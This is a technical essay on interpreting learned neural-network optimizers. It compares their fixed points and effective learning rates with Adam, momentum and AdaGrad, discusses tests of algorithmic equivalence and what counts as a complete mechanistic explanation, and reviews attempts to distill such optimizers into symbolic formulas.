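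Raising the learning rate near the minimum could be harmful on regression. For a bowl with condition number κ, momentum with the best α and β already has a learning rate κ/(κ + 1) times the largest stable value for that β, or 99% of it when κ is 100. Changing β can raise the limit by at most 20% in that case. An optimizer similar to momentum but with a much higher learning rate for small gradients would become unstable along the steepest direction. The parameters would oscillate until the gradients were large enough to bring the learning rate down again, so they would hover around the minimum instead of reaching it. This might be why the learned optimizer stops improving late in the regression runs while momentum continues, which the average-loss score hardly penalizes.

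### The same sweep on Adam

Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledge that the effect resembles that of RMSProp and Adam but say the mechanism is different. Running the same sweep on Adam is one way to check this. The calculation below is new and follows from Adam's equations without the bias correction.

Holding Adam's state at the fixed point for a gradient g*, where m = g* and s = (g*)², and feeding in a new gradient g gives the update function

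Δx(g) = −α·(β₁g* + (1 − β₁)g) / (√(β₂(g*)² + (1 − β₂)g²) + ε)

At g = 0, the denominator has zero slope, so only the numerator contributes to the effective learning rate:

η = α(1 − β₁) / (√β₂·|g*| + ε)

With α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the sweep gives the following values.

| Held gradient | Fixed point (m, s) | Effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.01, 0.0001) | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | (0.1, 0.01) | 0.001 |
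| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.0001 |
| −1 | (−1, 1) | 0.0001 |
| 10 | (10, 100) | 0.00001 |

Adam therefore also has fixed points that move with the value at which the gradient is held constant, and its effective learning rate is lower at the fixed points for large gradients. An investigator analyzing Adam without knowing its formula would have described it much like the GRUs, so gradient-dependent fixed points with flatter update functions are not in themselves a new mechanism.

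Adam's fixed points lie on a parabola because positive and negative gradients move m in opposite directions but s in the same direction. Gradients of 1 and −1 give the same s, and therefore the same learning rate, since s alone sets it. The two arms of the S-shaped curve instead lead to opposite ends.

The learning rates also differ in range. In Adam, η is inversely proportional to the held gradient until the gradient is small enough for ε to matter. The Rosenbrock sweep covers gradients from 0.001 to 1,000, over which Adam's effective learning rate would change by a factor of a million. The GRU's learning rates in that sweep all lie below about 0.002, and the lowest seems to match the tuned learning rate of momentum. The GRU adjusts its learning rate within limits and does not normalize its updates by the size of the gradient.

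### Momentum that saturates

Something simpler than Adam produces a similar pattern. Consider an invented optimizer with a single unit:

h(k+1) = tanh(0.9·h(k) + 0.1·g(k))

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.01·h(k+1)

For small gradients, the unit is equivalent to momentum with β = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.001. A large, constant gradient pushes h towards 1 or −1, where the tanh curve is flatter and a new gradient has less effect. This lowers the effective learning rate, although nobody designed the unit to adapt it.

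With one unit, the fixed points lie on a straight line. With a second unit, tanh(0.01·g), which saturates only at much larger gradients, they trace an S. When the gradient is held at 1, 10 and 100, the fixed points are (0.50, 0.01), (0.95, 0.10) and (1.00, 0.76), and negative gradients give their mirror images. As the gradient grows, most of the change is in the first unit until it nearly saturates, and then in the second.

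The next table compares Adam with the single saturating unit. "Held" means the gradient stays constant, and "alternating" means it keeps the given size but changes sign at every step.

| Gradient size | Adam, held | Adam, alternating | Saturating unit, held | Saturating unit, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00082 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00052 | 0.00082 |
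| 100 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00049 | 0.00049 |

Adam squares the gradients before averaging them, so alternating signs don't affect its effective learning rate. In the saturating unit, gradients of opposite sign partly cancel, so the learning rate falls less than it would if the signs matched, unless the gradients are very large. The unit's learning rate also never falls below 49% of its resting value.

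The two rules also recover at different speeds. If the gradient stays at 10 for many steps and then drops to zero, the saturating unit is back above 90% of its resting learning rate after five steps. With the default β₂, Adam's effective learning rate rises by only about 10% after 200 steps.

Anyone with the trained GRUs could measure their response to alternating gradients and their recovery after a large gradient. If both resembled those of the saturating unit, the learning-rate adaptation would result from storing momentum in a bounded memory. The published plots give this explanation some support. For each of the three tasks, they show the momentum line and the S-shaped curve in the same pair of principal components, which suggests that the GRUs use one memory for both momentum and learning-rate adaptation. Adam uses separate numbers for the two.

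Even then, meta-training could have determined the gradient size at which saturation begins. The two moons sweep covers gradients only from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the learning rate drops over that range. In the invented unit, a constant gradient of 0.1 lowers the learning rate by less than 1%. The GRU must therefore be much more sensitive to small gradients or have a much slower memory. Repeating the sweep on the same GRU before meta-training would show whether it already had either property.

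The best candidate for a new mechanism is therefore a momentum memory that lowers its own learning rate as it fills up, within limits that meta-training has matched to the task. This differs from Adam, but a designer could write it down in two lines.

### Separating time from gradient size

On regression, the zero-gradient run that gives the schedule ends at the fixed point for zero gradient, which is also the center of the S-shaped curve. The schedule's final learning rate must therefore equal the learning rate at the center of the curve. During a real run, the effects behind the schedule and the curve act on the same state, and neither plot shows which effect matters more for the loss.

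A modified optimizer could separate them. Let the state h evolve as usual, but compute the update as

Δx = w·F(h, 0) + [w·F(h̃, g) − w·F(h̃, 0)]

The first term is the step that the optimizer would take at zero gradient, which includes its momentum. The bracket is the immediate response to the new gradient, and it uses a substitute state h̃ that the experimenter chooses. Three choices are informative:

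- With h̃ fixed for the whole run, the immediate response never changes.
- With h̃ equal to the state after k steps of zero gradients, the response at step k follows the schedule and nothing else.
- With h̃ = h, the formula gives back the original optimizer.

If most of the improvement in average loss came from replacing the fixed state with the schedule, time would be the more important cause. If most of it came from replacing the schedule with the original optimizer, that would suggest the gradients matter more. The fixed state should be the best of several candidates, because a poor choice would make adaptation look more valuable than it is. The experiment tests only the immediate response, because the true state h still determines how long each gradient stays in memory.

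### The line of fixed points on MNIST

When the gradient is zero, the MNIST optimizer's states settle along a line of approximate fixed points, and the effective learning rate varies along that line from near zero to about 5. The optimizer can therefore give a parameter a high or low learning rate and keep it there without further input, whereas the other three optimizers each always return to a single rate.

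Adam has no such line, because s always decays to zero once the gradients stop. But AdaGrad, an older hand-designed rule, does have one. AdaGrad divides each update by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients:

s(k+1) = s(k) + g(k)²

x(k+1) = x(k) − α·g(k) / (√s(k+1) + ε)

At zero gradient, s doesn't change, so the values of s form a line of fixed points. The eigenvalue along this line is exactly 1, and the effective learning rate, α/(√s + ε), varies along it. Such a line is thus another feature that an existing rule already has.

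AdaGrad can move along its line in only one direction, because its sum of squared gradients never shrinks and so its learning rate never rises. To test whether the MNIST optimizer can move both ways, one could let a state settle on the line, feed in a short burst of gradients, return the gradient to zero and see where the state settles next. Repeating this with bursts of different sizes, signs and lengths would show how the learning rate depends on past gradients. The optimizer would behave like AdaGrad if every burst lowered the learning rate by an amount that depended on the sum of squares, but not if some bursts raised it or if the sign of the gradients mattered.

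### Weights, biases and layers

The convolutional network in the MNIST task has several layers, each with weights and biases. Maheswaranathan and colleagues grouped the optimizer's states by layer and parameter type and found that weights and biases followed separate trajectories. They suspect that the states for different kinds of parameters settle at different points along the line of fixed points, which gives those parameters different learning rates. But they warn that this evidence is correlational, not causal.

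The warning is especially important because the optimizer is coordinate-wise. All copies of the GRU share their weights and starting state, so their trajectories can separate only because their gradients differ. In a convolutional layer, for example, the gradient of a bias adds up error signals from every position in the image, while the gradient of a weight first multiplies each signal by an input that may be close to zero. Any rule that tracks past gradient sizes, including Adam, would separate the two groups, so the separation alone doesn't show that the learned optimizer recognizes biases.

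Testing the claim that the optimizer tunes itself to layers and parameter types therefore requires changing the state directly. Midway through a run, one could pair each bias with a random weight and swap their positions along the line of fixed points, without changing the rest of each state, including the stored momentum. As a control, one could swap parameters of the same layer and type that are as far apart on the line as the weight-bias pairs. If the weight-bias swaps raised the later loss much more than the control swaps, the difference between the groups would matter for training.

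To test whether layer and type are the right categories, a variation would move every parameter to the average position of its group instead of exchanging positions. If the loss hardly changed, one learning rate per group would describe the optimizer well. If the loss rose as much as when all parameters moved to one common position, the useful information would lie in differences between individual parameters, which the grouping would only roughly summarize.

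Replaying recorded gradients could identify what the optimizer responds to. The state depends only on the sequence of gradients, so one could take the sequence from a bias, rescale it to the typical size of a weight's gradients, and run it through the GRU without training anything. If the state ended up among the weights' states, gradient size would explain the separation between the groups. Shuffling the order of the gradients, or their signs, would test whether the optimizer responds to those too.

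In VeLO, the differences between tensors are much larger. Metz and colleagues found step sizes up to six orders of magnitude apart within a single task. Some of this difference comes from VeLO's formula rather than from meta-training, because the formula multiplies each update by the norm of the tensor's parameters, which gives tensors with larger norms larger steps. VeLO also receives each tensor's number of dimensions, which usually distinguishes a bias vector from a weight matrix. The GRU has no comparable input.

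*PyLO* reports an experiment showing that how parameters are grouped into tensors can affect how well a learned optimizer performs. Programmers can store a transformer's query, key and value matrices as three tensors or join them into one. The network computes the same thing either way, and a purely coordinate-wise optimizer such as Adam makes the same updates. VeLO and μLO make different updates because they use statistics of whole tensors, and both performed better when the matrices were separate. This is causal evidence that tensor-level information matters in those optimizers, though it doesn't show which statistic is responsible.

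More information about each tensor doesn't always help, however. When Moudgil and colleagues gave Celo's scheduler statistics for each tensor, Celo scored 1.19, compared with 1.20 without them. Celo's update rule already receives features of each parameter's gradient history, so it may already make the necessary distinctions without the scheduler's help.

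## What a complete account of an update rule would have to show

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found momentum, gradient clipping, learning-rate schedules and learning-rate adaptation in their learned optimizers. Whether this list explains the whole update rule depends on what it means for a network to contain "momentum" and on what else must be true for the list to count as complete.

### Three senses of "the same technique"

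A part of a learned optimizer can match a known technique in three senses, each stricter than the one above it:

- It has the same effect if it changes the updates in the same direction under the same conditions. RMSProp and the GRUs, for example, both lower the effective learning rate after large gradients.
- It is the same algorithm if it produces the same updates for every sequence of gradients, given suitable starting states.
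- It has the same implementation if, in addition, a fixed and reversible translation turns one state into the other at every step.

Zhao, Lessard and Udell (2021), in *An automatic system to detect equivalence between iterative algorithms*, give an example that separates algorithm from implementation. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2 keeps one number per parameter. A second rule keeps two:

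x₁(k+1) = 3x₁(k) − 2x₂(k) + 0.2·g(k)

x₂(k+1) = x₁(k)

The second rule takes the gradient g at the point 2x₂ − x₁, which moves by exactly −0.2·g at every step. The two rules therefore use the same gradients and take the same steps. But the second rule has eigenvalues of 1 and 2, so part of its state doubles at every step and cancels only in the combination 2x₂ − x₁. Someone who looked only at the eigenvalues would call the rule unstable, and on a real computer it would be, because rounding errors in the doubling part would ruin the steps after about fifty iterations.

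### Testing for the same algorithm

Linear rules can be compared exactly by their transfer functions, formulas that summarize how a linear system responds to any input sequence. Zhao and colleagues prove that two linear algorithms that call the same functions at each step are the same algorithm if and only if their transfer functions are identical. An equivalent check is to feed each rule a single gradient followed by zeros and compare the resulting steps. In a linearized learned optimizer, those steps are w·b, w·J·b, w·J²·b and so on.

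*Algebraic characterization of equivalence between oracle-based iterative algorithms* (Lessard and Udell, 2025) calculates the transfer functions of momentum and Nesterov's method. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.9, its formulas give the following responses to a single gradient of 1. For Nesterov's method, the steps are those of the point where it evaluates the gradient.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
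|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | −0.01 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Momentum | −0.01 | −0.009 | −0.0081 | −0.1 |
| Nesterov's method | −0.019 | −0.0081 | −0.00729 | −0.1 |

The steps of momentum and Nesterov's method have the same total, and after the second step both decay by 10% per step. They are distinguished only by the ratio of the second step to the first, which is 0.9 for momentum and 0.43 for Nesterov's method. In a GRU with a single active mode, the ratio between successive steps is constant, so the GRU can implement momentum but not Nesterov's method.

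Lessard and Udell also examined four "unified" momentum methods that other researchers had proposed separately. All four have transfer functions of the form

−a(z − c) / ((z − 1)(z − b))

and can therefore imitate one another exactly. Here z is the variable of the transfer function, and a, b and c are constants. Three steps are enough to identify a rule in this family. The first step gives a, the ratio of the third to the second gives b, and c is b minus the ratio of the second to the first. Momentum has c = 0, and gradient descent has c = b.

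A trained network will never pass a test of exact equality, so an investigator has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Small differences in β can matter. Values of 0.90 and 0.91 give the same first step, but the total movement is 11% larger with 0.91.

The test also covers only linear rules that stay the same over time. Lessard and Udell exclude learning rates that depend on the iteration number, which they regard as switching between fixed algorithms. Zhao and colleagues point out that the test fails to recognize even gradient descent if it is rewritten to store the exponential of each parameter. Clipping and learning-rate adaptation are nonlinear, and a schedule changes over time, so the test can check only momentum among the four mechanisms.

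A different kind of test can show that a nonlinear rule does not implement a particular algorithm. In *Meta-Learning Bidirectional Update Rules*, Sandler, Vladymyrov and colleagues (2021) meta-trained a rule that changes a network's weights without receiving gradients. They wanted to know whether it was still gradient descent on some unknown loss. If it were, the derivative of weight i's update with respect to weight j would equal the derivative of weight j's update with respect to weight i, because both would be the same second derivative of that loss times the same constant.

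Sandler and colleagues computed these derivatives for a network with one hidden layer of 20 units learning Boolean functions such as XOR. The two sides differed by more than the numerical error, so the rule isn't gradient descent on any loss. They note that the rule could still be gradient descent under another measure of distance, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix that depends on the weights.

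RMSProp and Adam also fail this test, so failing it doesn't make a rule new. Suppose the loss has a mixed second derivative of 1 between two parameters, whose effective learning rates are 0.01 and 0.001. With the optimizer's state held fixed, the first parameter's update changes by −0.01 per unit increase in the second parameter, while the second parameter's update changes by −0.001 per unit increase in the first. Clipping only one coordinate also breaks the symmetry.

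### What the findings show in each sense

| Mechanism | Same effect | Same algorithm | Same implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Yes, on all four tasks | Almost exactly in the regression GRU that became momentum; otherwise only near a fixed point | In that GRU, one direction of the state acts as the velocity |
| Clipping | Yes on Rosenbrock, hardly at all on regression | Untested | No: bounded units replace a threshold |
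| Schedule | Yes on regression and MNIST, at zero gradient | Untested with real gradients | No: a drifting state replaces a step counter |
| Adaptation | Yes, large gradients lower the learning rate | No: the learning rate varies far less than Adam's | No: no separate average of squared gradients is known |

Maheswaranathan and colleagues claim that the adaptation is new in how it is implemented. A new implementation of a known algorithm would be of little use to someone designing optimizers, who needs different updates. The limited range of the learning rate does change the updates, so it is more interesting than the S-shaped curve of fixed points.

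On MNIST, the effective learning rate was much lower for biases than for weights, and within each type it was higher in later layers. At the start of training, biases also had larger gradients than weights in the later layers. Like the separate trajectories, this pattern is a match in effect only, because any rule that tracks gradient size could produce it.

### The argument for completeness

Four premises have to hold before one can conclude that the named mechanisms fully explain a learned optimizer:

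1. Presence: the trained network contains the mechanisms.
2. Causation: the mechanisms produce the updates.
3. Reproduction: together, they reproduce the updates over the states that the optimizer visits.
4. Advantage: they explain why the optimizer beats tuned baselines.

The claim that these mechanisms are present has the most support. A plot supports each one, and momentum appears on all four tasks. The main weakness is that some of these findings follow partly from the architecture, because almost any recurrent network with a linear readout looks like a sum of momentum rules near a fixed point, and every GRU saturates eventually.

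The causal evidence covers single steps. The researchers intervened on the network by moving its state along the momentum direction and recomputing the update function, and the next update changed as it would under momentum. But apart from running one mode of the momentum-like GRU on its own, they report no experiment that removes or isolates a mechanism during a run and measures the loss.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, gives formulas for the missing measurements. Necessity is the share of performance that a network loses when researchers replace a component's activity with reference values. Sufficiency is the share that remains when they replace the activity of everything else. To measure the necessity of momentum, one could reset the state's momentum coordinate to its resting value at every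 step and record how much less the loss falls. Resetting a random direction instead would provide a control.

Testing one mechanism at a time could be misleading. Clipping and learning-rate adaptation both protect against large gradients, so removing either might do little harm even if removing both would make the run diverge. Each would then score low on necessity, although the optimizer needs at least one of them. The experiment therefore has to include removing mechanisms in combination.

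The published account is least complete on reproduction. Maheswaranathan and colleagues write that they "still lack a holistic picture" of how the mechanisms fit together, and they leave extracting a compressed optimizer to future work. Later attempts to replace learned optimizers with simpler rules directly test whether such compression is possible.

Knowing that an optimizer uses momentum, clipping, a schedule and adaptation doesn't determine its update rule. Clipping can apply to the gradient or to the finished step. A schedule can multiply the incoming gradient or the whole step, and adaptation can depend on past squared gradients or on the velocity. These three choices alone give eight rules, which can behave very differently.

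Suppose an optimizer with momentum β = 0.9 has a velocity of −0.1, and the schedule cuts its multiplier from 1 to 0.1 just as the gradients fall to zero. The stored velocity then moves the parameter by another −0.9 in total if the multiplier applies only to incoming gradients, but by −0.09 if it applies to the whole step.

The choice of measure for reproduction also matters. Barez and colleagues list unexplained variance as one measure of completeness, meaning the squared error of a reconstruction relative to the variance of the original. For updates, this measure could be low even when a rule fails badly. Suppose a run takes one step of length 1 and then 199 steps of length 0.01, all in the same direction. A rule that copied the first step and then stopped would leave only about 2% of the variance unexplained but miss two thirds of the distance.

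The evidence for the advantage premise is weaker still. Maheswaranathan and colleagues credit part of the gain to adaptation, but they don't measure how much each mechanism contributes. The baselines had no learning-rate schedules or gradient clipping. The backward-sloping update function on MNIST also has no known purpose.

A simplified update rule might perform nearly as well as the original but explain none of its advantage over standard optimizers. Suppose that a network's average loss is 1 without training, 0.12 when trained with tuned momentum and 0.10 when trained with the GRU. A simplified GRU that reached 0.12 would recover about 98% of the reduction in loss, but none of the improvement over momentum. To test whether the simplified version explains the GRU's advantage, improvement has to be measured from the best baseline, not from the untrained network.

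### An explanation with gaps

In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher of science Craver calls an account a mechanism sketch if it identifies some parts of a system and leaves others open. A sketch can mark its gaps with question marks or empty boxes, but it can also hide them behind "filler terms" such as "encode" or "process", which name a role without giving the activity that fills it. These terms are harmless as placeholders, but people who forget that they are placeholders have only an "illusion of understanding".

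For the GRU that learned momentum, the researchers can replace the word "momentum" with an equation and two numbers that almost exactly reproduce the optimizer's behaviour, so by this standard the word is not a filler term. "Learning-rate adaptation" is closer to a filler term. It names what happens after large gradients, but nobody has published an equation that gives the GRU's learning rate from its gradient history. Some parts of the account are complete, but how the mechanisms combine is an acknowledged gap, so the account as a whole fits Craver's description of a sketch.

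Craver also distinguishes models of how a system could work from models of how it does work. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but people don't multiply that way. Similarly, a formula that copied a learned optimizer's updates could satisfy the reproduction premise and still be wrong about the mechanism. Craver's main example is Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 model of the nerve impulse. It predicted many electrical properties of neurons, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that it didn't explain them.

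The comparison with neuroscience is imperfect because Hodgkin and Huxley didn't know the parts of the nerve cell's mechanism, whereas the GRU's equations and trained weights are available. Together they reproduce every update but provide little understanding of the optimizer. Craver similarly writes that an ideally complete description of a mechanism would include too much for people to use. He denies that more detail always makes an explanation better, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. An account of the optimizers should be much shorter than the full equations and weights but leave out nothing important.

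One way to judge what is important is by which questions readers can answer with the description. Craver adopts the philosopher James Woodward's view that an explanation shows how a system would behave if conditions were different. For a learned optimizer, those conditions might be gradients ten times as large, a run of 2,000 steps, or a different starting state.

### The case for partial accounts

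Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, extend the idea of a sketch to functional analysis, which explains a capacity by what its components do. They see a functional analysis as a mechanism sketch that leaves out some of the structure, and adding the missing structure makes it a full explanation. Barrett (2014), in *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*, disagrees and argues that psychological explanations can have explanatory force even when nobody knows the neurological details.

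Momentum is a good example for Barrett's side. The accumulation of past gradients explains why an optimizer speeds up along a shallow valley, and learning which of the 256 units store the velocity would add nothing to that explanation. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* suggests that the dispute may depend on whether one can define a task independently of the mechanism that performs it. This is easy in optimization, because the meta-objective defines the task without reference to the optimizer's state.

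A partial account can also be enough to improve an optimizer. A designer could take the self-limiting momentum that the S-shaped curve suggests and test it on new problems. It could be useful even if the GRU turned out to do something else.

Prediction is harder with a partial account, because two optimizers can agree on every tested run and differ on others. The GRU's drifting schedule and one tied to the planned length of the run, like VeLO's, might agree over 200 steps but would diverge in a longer run. Someone who knew only that both had a warm-up and a decay couldn't predict this difference, so the implementation matters here even to someone who cares only about the updates.

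### Faithfulness, completeness and uniqueness

Researchers who study language models face the same problem and have begun to agree on standards. They often explain a behaviour with a circuit, a small set of components they hold responsible for it. They often call a circuit faithful if it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. They propose judging an explanation on five dimensions: whether its importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether it is stable, whether it is causally valid, and whether people can use it.

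The 2020 study was not designed to meet these standards, and it meets some better than others. For the momentum-like GRU, one mode accounts for nearly all the behaviour, far more than a typical circuit does. There is no comparable figure for the four best optimizers. On stability, the study reports some agreement across random seeds and network sizes, but not how much the eigenvalues or schedules vary between seeds. It also did not test whether knowing the mechanisms helps people predict an optimizer's behaviour.

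Barez and colleagues also describe causal scrubbing, which would suit learned optimizers well. Researchers replace a network's activity with its activity on another input, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if their explanation is correct. To test a claim that only velocity, effective learning rate and position in the schedule matter in an optimizer's state, one could pause a run, replace each parameter's state with a randomly chosen state that has the same three values, and continue.

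If the later loss stayed the same, those three quantities would carry all the information in the state that affects the loss. If the loss rose, the state would contain something else that matters, provided the replacements matched closely enough. Researchers could use this to test completeness before working out how the mechanisms combine.

More than one explanation can pass such tests. For the linear part of an optimizer, the possibilities are limited. Zhao and colleagues explain that all descriptions with the smallest possible state can be converted into one another by an invertible linear map, so they share the same eigenvalues. Even equivalent descriptions can suggest different interpretations. Zhao and colleagues discuss four methods, some used to train image generators, that produce identical steps from suitable starting points. One seems to look ahead using the current loss, and another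 using the previous loss.

Nonlinear networks leave more room for disagreement about which mechanisms they use. For example, the single saturating unit from the discussion of gradient size passes its velocity h through a tanh. With h at 0.5, a zero gradient still moves the parameter by −0.0042, which looks like momentum. From h = 0, a gradient of 100 moves it by only −0.01 instead of −0.1, which looks like clipping. A gradient held at 10 roughly halves the effective learning rate, which looks like adaptation. An investigator could report three mechanisms or just one, a velocity that can't exceed a limit, and both descriptions would fit every update.

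If clipping and adaptation were separate mechanisms, it should be possible to change the network so that it loses one and keeps the other. Replacing the tanh with a linear function removes both and leaves ordinary momentum. To run the same test on a trained GRU, one could find the units whose saturation makes the update function nonlinear at the initial state, make them linear, and repeat the sweep over constant gradients. If the effective learning rate no longer fell for large gradients, this would indicate that clipping and adaptation are the same mechanism in the GRU too.

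## Replacing a learned optimizer with a simpler rule

The most direct test of an explanation is to write down the update rule it implies and run that rule in place of the network. If the explanation is complete, the rule should reproduce the network's updates and its advantage over standard optimizers.

Researchers can compare the rule with the network in two ways. In a replay, the network optimizes a problem as usual while the rule receives the same gradients and computes its own updates, which are recorded but not applied. In a takeover, the rule updates the parameters itself, so from the second step on it can receive gradients that never occurred in the network's run. The usual score for a replay is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the rule's mean squared error to the variance of the network's updates. The score for a takeover is the loss.

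The two scores can conflict. Suppose the original optimizer is gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, run for 200 steps on the loss ½x² from x = 1. The table compares it with two invented replacements.

| Update | R² in a replay | Average loss in a takeover | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1g (original) | 1 | 0.0132 | practically 0 |
| −0.1g + 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.0155 | 0.00125 |
| −0.15g | 0.72 | 0.0090 | practically 0 |

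The constant error of 0.005 hardly affects R², because the early updates are much larger, but it stops the parameter at 0.05 instead of 0. The third rule makes every step 50% too long, which speeds up convergence but lowers R², because the rule describes the learned optimizer less accurately. A replacement test therefore needs both a replay and a takeover.

### Distilling a network into a formula

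Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, turned learned optimizers into formulas by symbolic regression, which searches for the form of a formula and its constants at the same time. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Meta-train a learned optimizer. In the first experiment this was an LSTM like that of Andrychowicz and colleagues, trained on small networks that classify MNIST digits.
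2. Run it and record 5,000 samples of its inputs and outputs.
3. Rescale the inputs to a variance of 1 and give the search the latest 20 gradients.
4. Start with 200 candidate formulas. Change them at random, for example by altering a constant or inserting an operator, and keep the ones that fit best. Repeat this 300 times.
5. Choose one formula from the resulting list, which runs from simple to complicated.

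The formula has no state, so those 20 gradients are the only information it has about the past. That is nearly enough for momentum with β = 0.9, where older gradients carry 12% of the total weight, but with β = 0.99 they carry 82%.

One of the formulas they obtained is

Δx(t) = 0.013·e^(−0.835·asinh(t)) · [erfc(sinh(g(t)) + Σ cᵢ·tanh(g(t−i))) − 1]

where i runs from 0 to 19. The first factor shrinks with the step number t, from 0.0062 at step 1 to 0.0011 at step 10 and 0.00016 at step 100. The bracket equals −erf of the sum inside it. This is an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1, so it limits the step much as clipping does. Zheng and colleagues identify a decaying step size, a momentum-like sum of past gradients, and several clipping or normalizing functions.

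This is close to the list that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found by other means, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The LSTM doesn't receive t, so the decaying factor must represent something in its state, which could be a clock or a memory of gradients more than 20 steps old. Zheng and colleagues also don't report the values of cᵢ. The sum is momentum if these are positive and shrink with i, but not if their signs alternate.

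The choice of operators also makes the search more likely to return formulas that look like known optimizers. Zheng and colleagues included arithmetic, powers, roots and exponentials because momentum and Adam consist of them. They added functions such as tanh and erfc because learned optimizers use them internally or because these functions limit large values. When they removed the hyperbolic functions, such as tanh and sinh, and repeated the search on an LSTM, R² fell only from 0.54 to 0.53, so the data gave little evidence about whether those functions belonged in the rule.

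### The losses of networks and formulas

For the takeover, Zheng and colleagues meta-trained the optimizers on an MNIST classifier with layers of 50 and 20 units and tested them on one with layers of 50, 20, 20 and 12 units. The table lists the losses for five optimizers. "Better training" means meta-training with a curriculum and imitation of existing optimizers.

| Learned optimizer | Loss with the network | Loss with the formula |
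|---|---|---|
| LSTM on raw gradients, better training | 0.19 ± 0.16 | 0.33 ± 0.19 |
| Optimizer of Lv and colleagues | 0.12 ± 0.07 | 0.14 ± 0.09 |
| The same, better training | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |
| Smaller version | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.10 ± 0.06 |
| Smaller version, extra inputs | 0.08 ± 0.05 | 0.09 ± 0.04 |

Every formula did worse than its network, but each gap was smaller than the spread of the results. Comparing each formula with its network on the same starting weights and batches would remove much of that spread. The comparison also lacks a tuned standard optimizer, so it doesn't show how much of each network's advantage its formula kept.

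The gap is widest for the LSTM, which is also the optimizer most like the GRUs of the 2020 study, since both receive only raw gradients. The other four receive gradients and averaged gradients after Adam's division, so their formulas only had to reproduce what the network did after that division.

### What an R² of 0.88 can establish

Zheng and colleagues checked their method on rules they already knew. Using gradients from a large image classifier, the search recovered gradient descent exactly and momentum with an R² of 0.97. For Adam, it found the right structure, a weighted sum of past gradients divided by the root of a sum of squares, but added unnecessary asinh terms to the numerator, with an R² of 0.89.

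The formula that Zheng and colleagues distilled from their best learned optimizer (last row of the table) is a weighted sum of recent inputs, each passed through a tanh. Its R² is 0.88, which they regard as accurate enough. But an R² of 0.88 can't establish that the formula is the learned optimizer's rule, because the method can reach 0.89 on Adam with a formula that isn't Adam.

Their appendix contains a harder set of checks, on a ten-parameter test function and a small MNIST network:

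| Optimizer | R², test function | R², MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum, β = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Adam, β₁ = β₂ = 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| LSTM on raw gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Optimizer of Lv and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Smaller version, extra inputs | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Momentum with β = 0.5 is almost exactly a weighted sum of the last 20 gradients, so a nearly perfect formula was available, but the search missed it. The formula it found for the LSTM misses about half the variance, and it did even worse on Adam, whose update rule is known. The scores therefore depend heavily on how hard the search is with the given inputs. A low score doesn't show that a network's rule is complicated, so the LSTM result is inconclusive.

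The formulas can still be useful. Zheng and colleagues took the formula from their best optimizer and retrained its constants on a 23.5-million-parameter image classifier, which raised the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.3% to 95.4%, about the same as the best tuned gradient descent in their comparison (95.3%). The retrained formula is a new optimizer, so its success isn't evidence about the network the original formula came from. A more complicated formula, with twice the complexity score, reached only 12%, close to the 10% of random guessing.

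### Memory length and complexity

Zheng and colleagues also used the formulas to calculate two measures of interpretability. The "temporal perception field" is the average age of the gradients in a formula, weighted by the absolute size of their coefficients:

Σ i·|cᵢ| / Σ |cᵢ|

For momentum this is β/(1 − β), or 9 steps when β is 0.9. The second measure, "mapping complexity", is the complexity score of the simplest formula whose error stays below a chosen threshold.

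Zheng and colleagues report an average age of 25.2 steps for the LSTM on raw gradients and 27.4 for the version with better training. The only window length they state is 20 gradients. If these are numbered 0 to 19, the average can't exceed 19, even if all the weight is on the oldest one. An average of 25.2 requires at least 27 gradients, or about 51 if they all have equal weight, so they either used a longer window for these optimizers or calculated the measure differently. Their conclusion that optimizers with longer memories converge faster relies partly on these two values.

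Both measures also depend on what counts as an input. Adam gets an average age of 0 and a complexity of 1 because Zheng and colleagues treat its averaged, normalized gradient as the input. Lv and colleagues' optimizer has an average age of 5.3 steps for the same input. If β₁ = 0.9, the gradients averaged in that input are about 9 steps old on average, so the total is about 14 steps. A rule can therefore score low because the complexity is in its inputs instead of its formula.

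### A linear formula that harmed training

A formula can fit much better than this and still fail. In *Augmenting Supervised Learning by Meta-learning Unsupervised Local Rules*, Cheng, Lansdell and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers of clothing images with two updates per example. One was ordinary gradient descent. The other came from a small meta-learned network whose only inputs were each connection's weight, the activity vᵢ of the neuron before it, and the activity vⱼ of the neuron after it. Adding the second update improved the median accuracy over 100 runs.

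The researchers then averaged the outputs of the 100 meta-learned networks at each input. A linear dependence on vⱼ explained almost all the variance of this average, which was roughly

Δw = 2·vⱼ

But when they applied this formula directly, without meta-learning, the classifiers did worse than with gradient descent alone.

Cheng and colleagues suggest three explanations. The networks may have learned a useful rule early in training but changed by epoch 20, the time of the analysis, to one that merely protects finished weights. Or each network may have learned its own complicated rule, and only the average was linear. For example, if half the networks add vⱼ² to the update and the other half subtract it, the term cancels in the average. Finally, the best rule may change throughout training, so no fixed formula would work.

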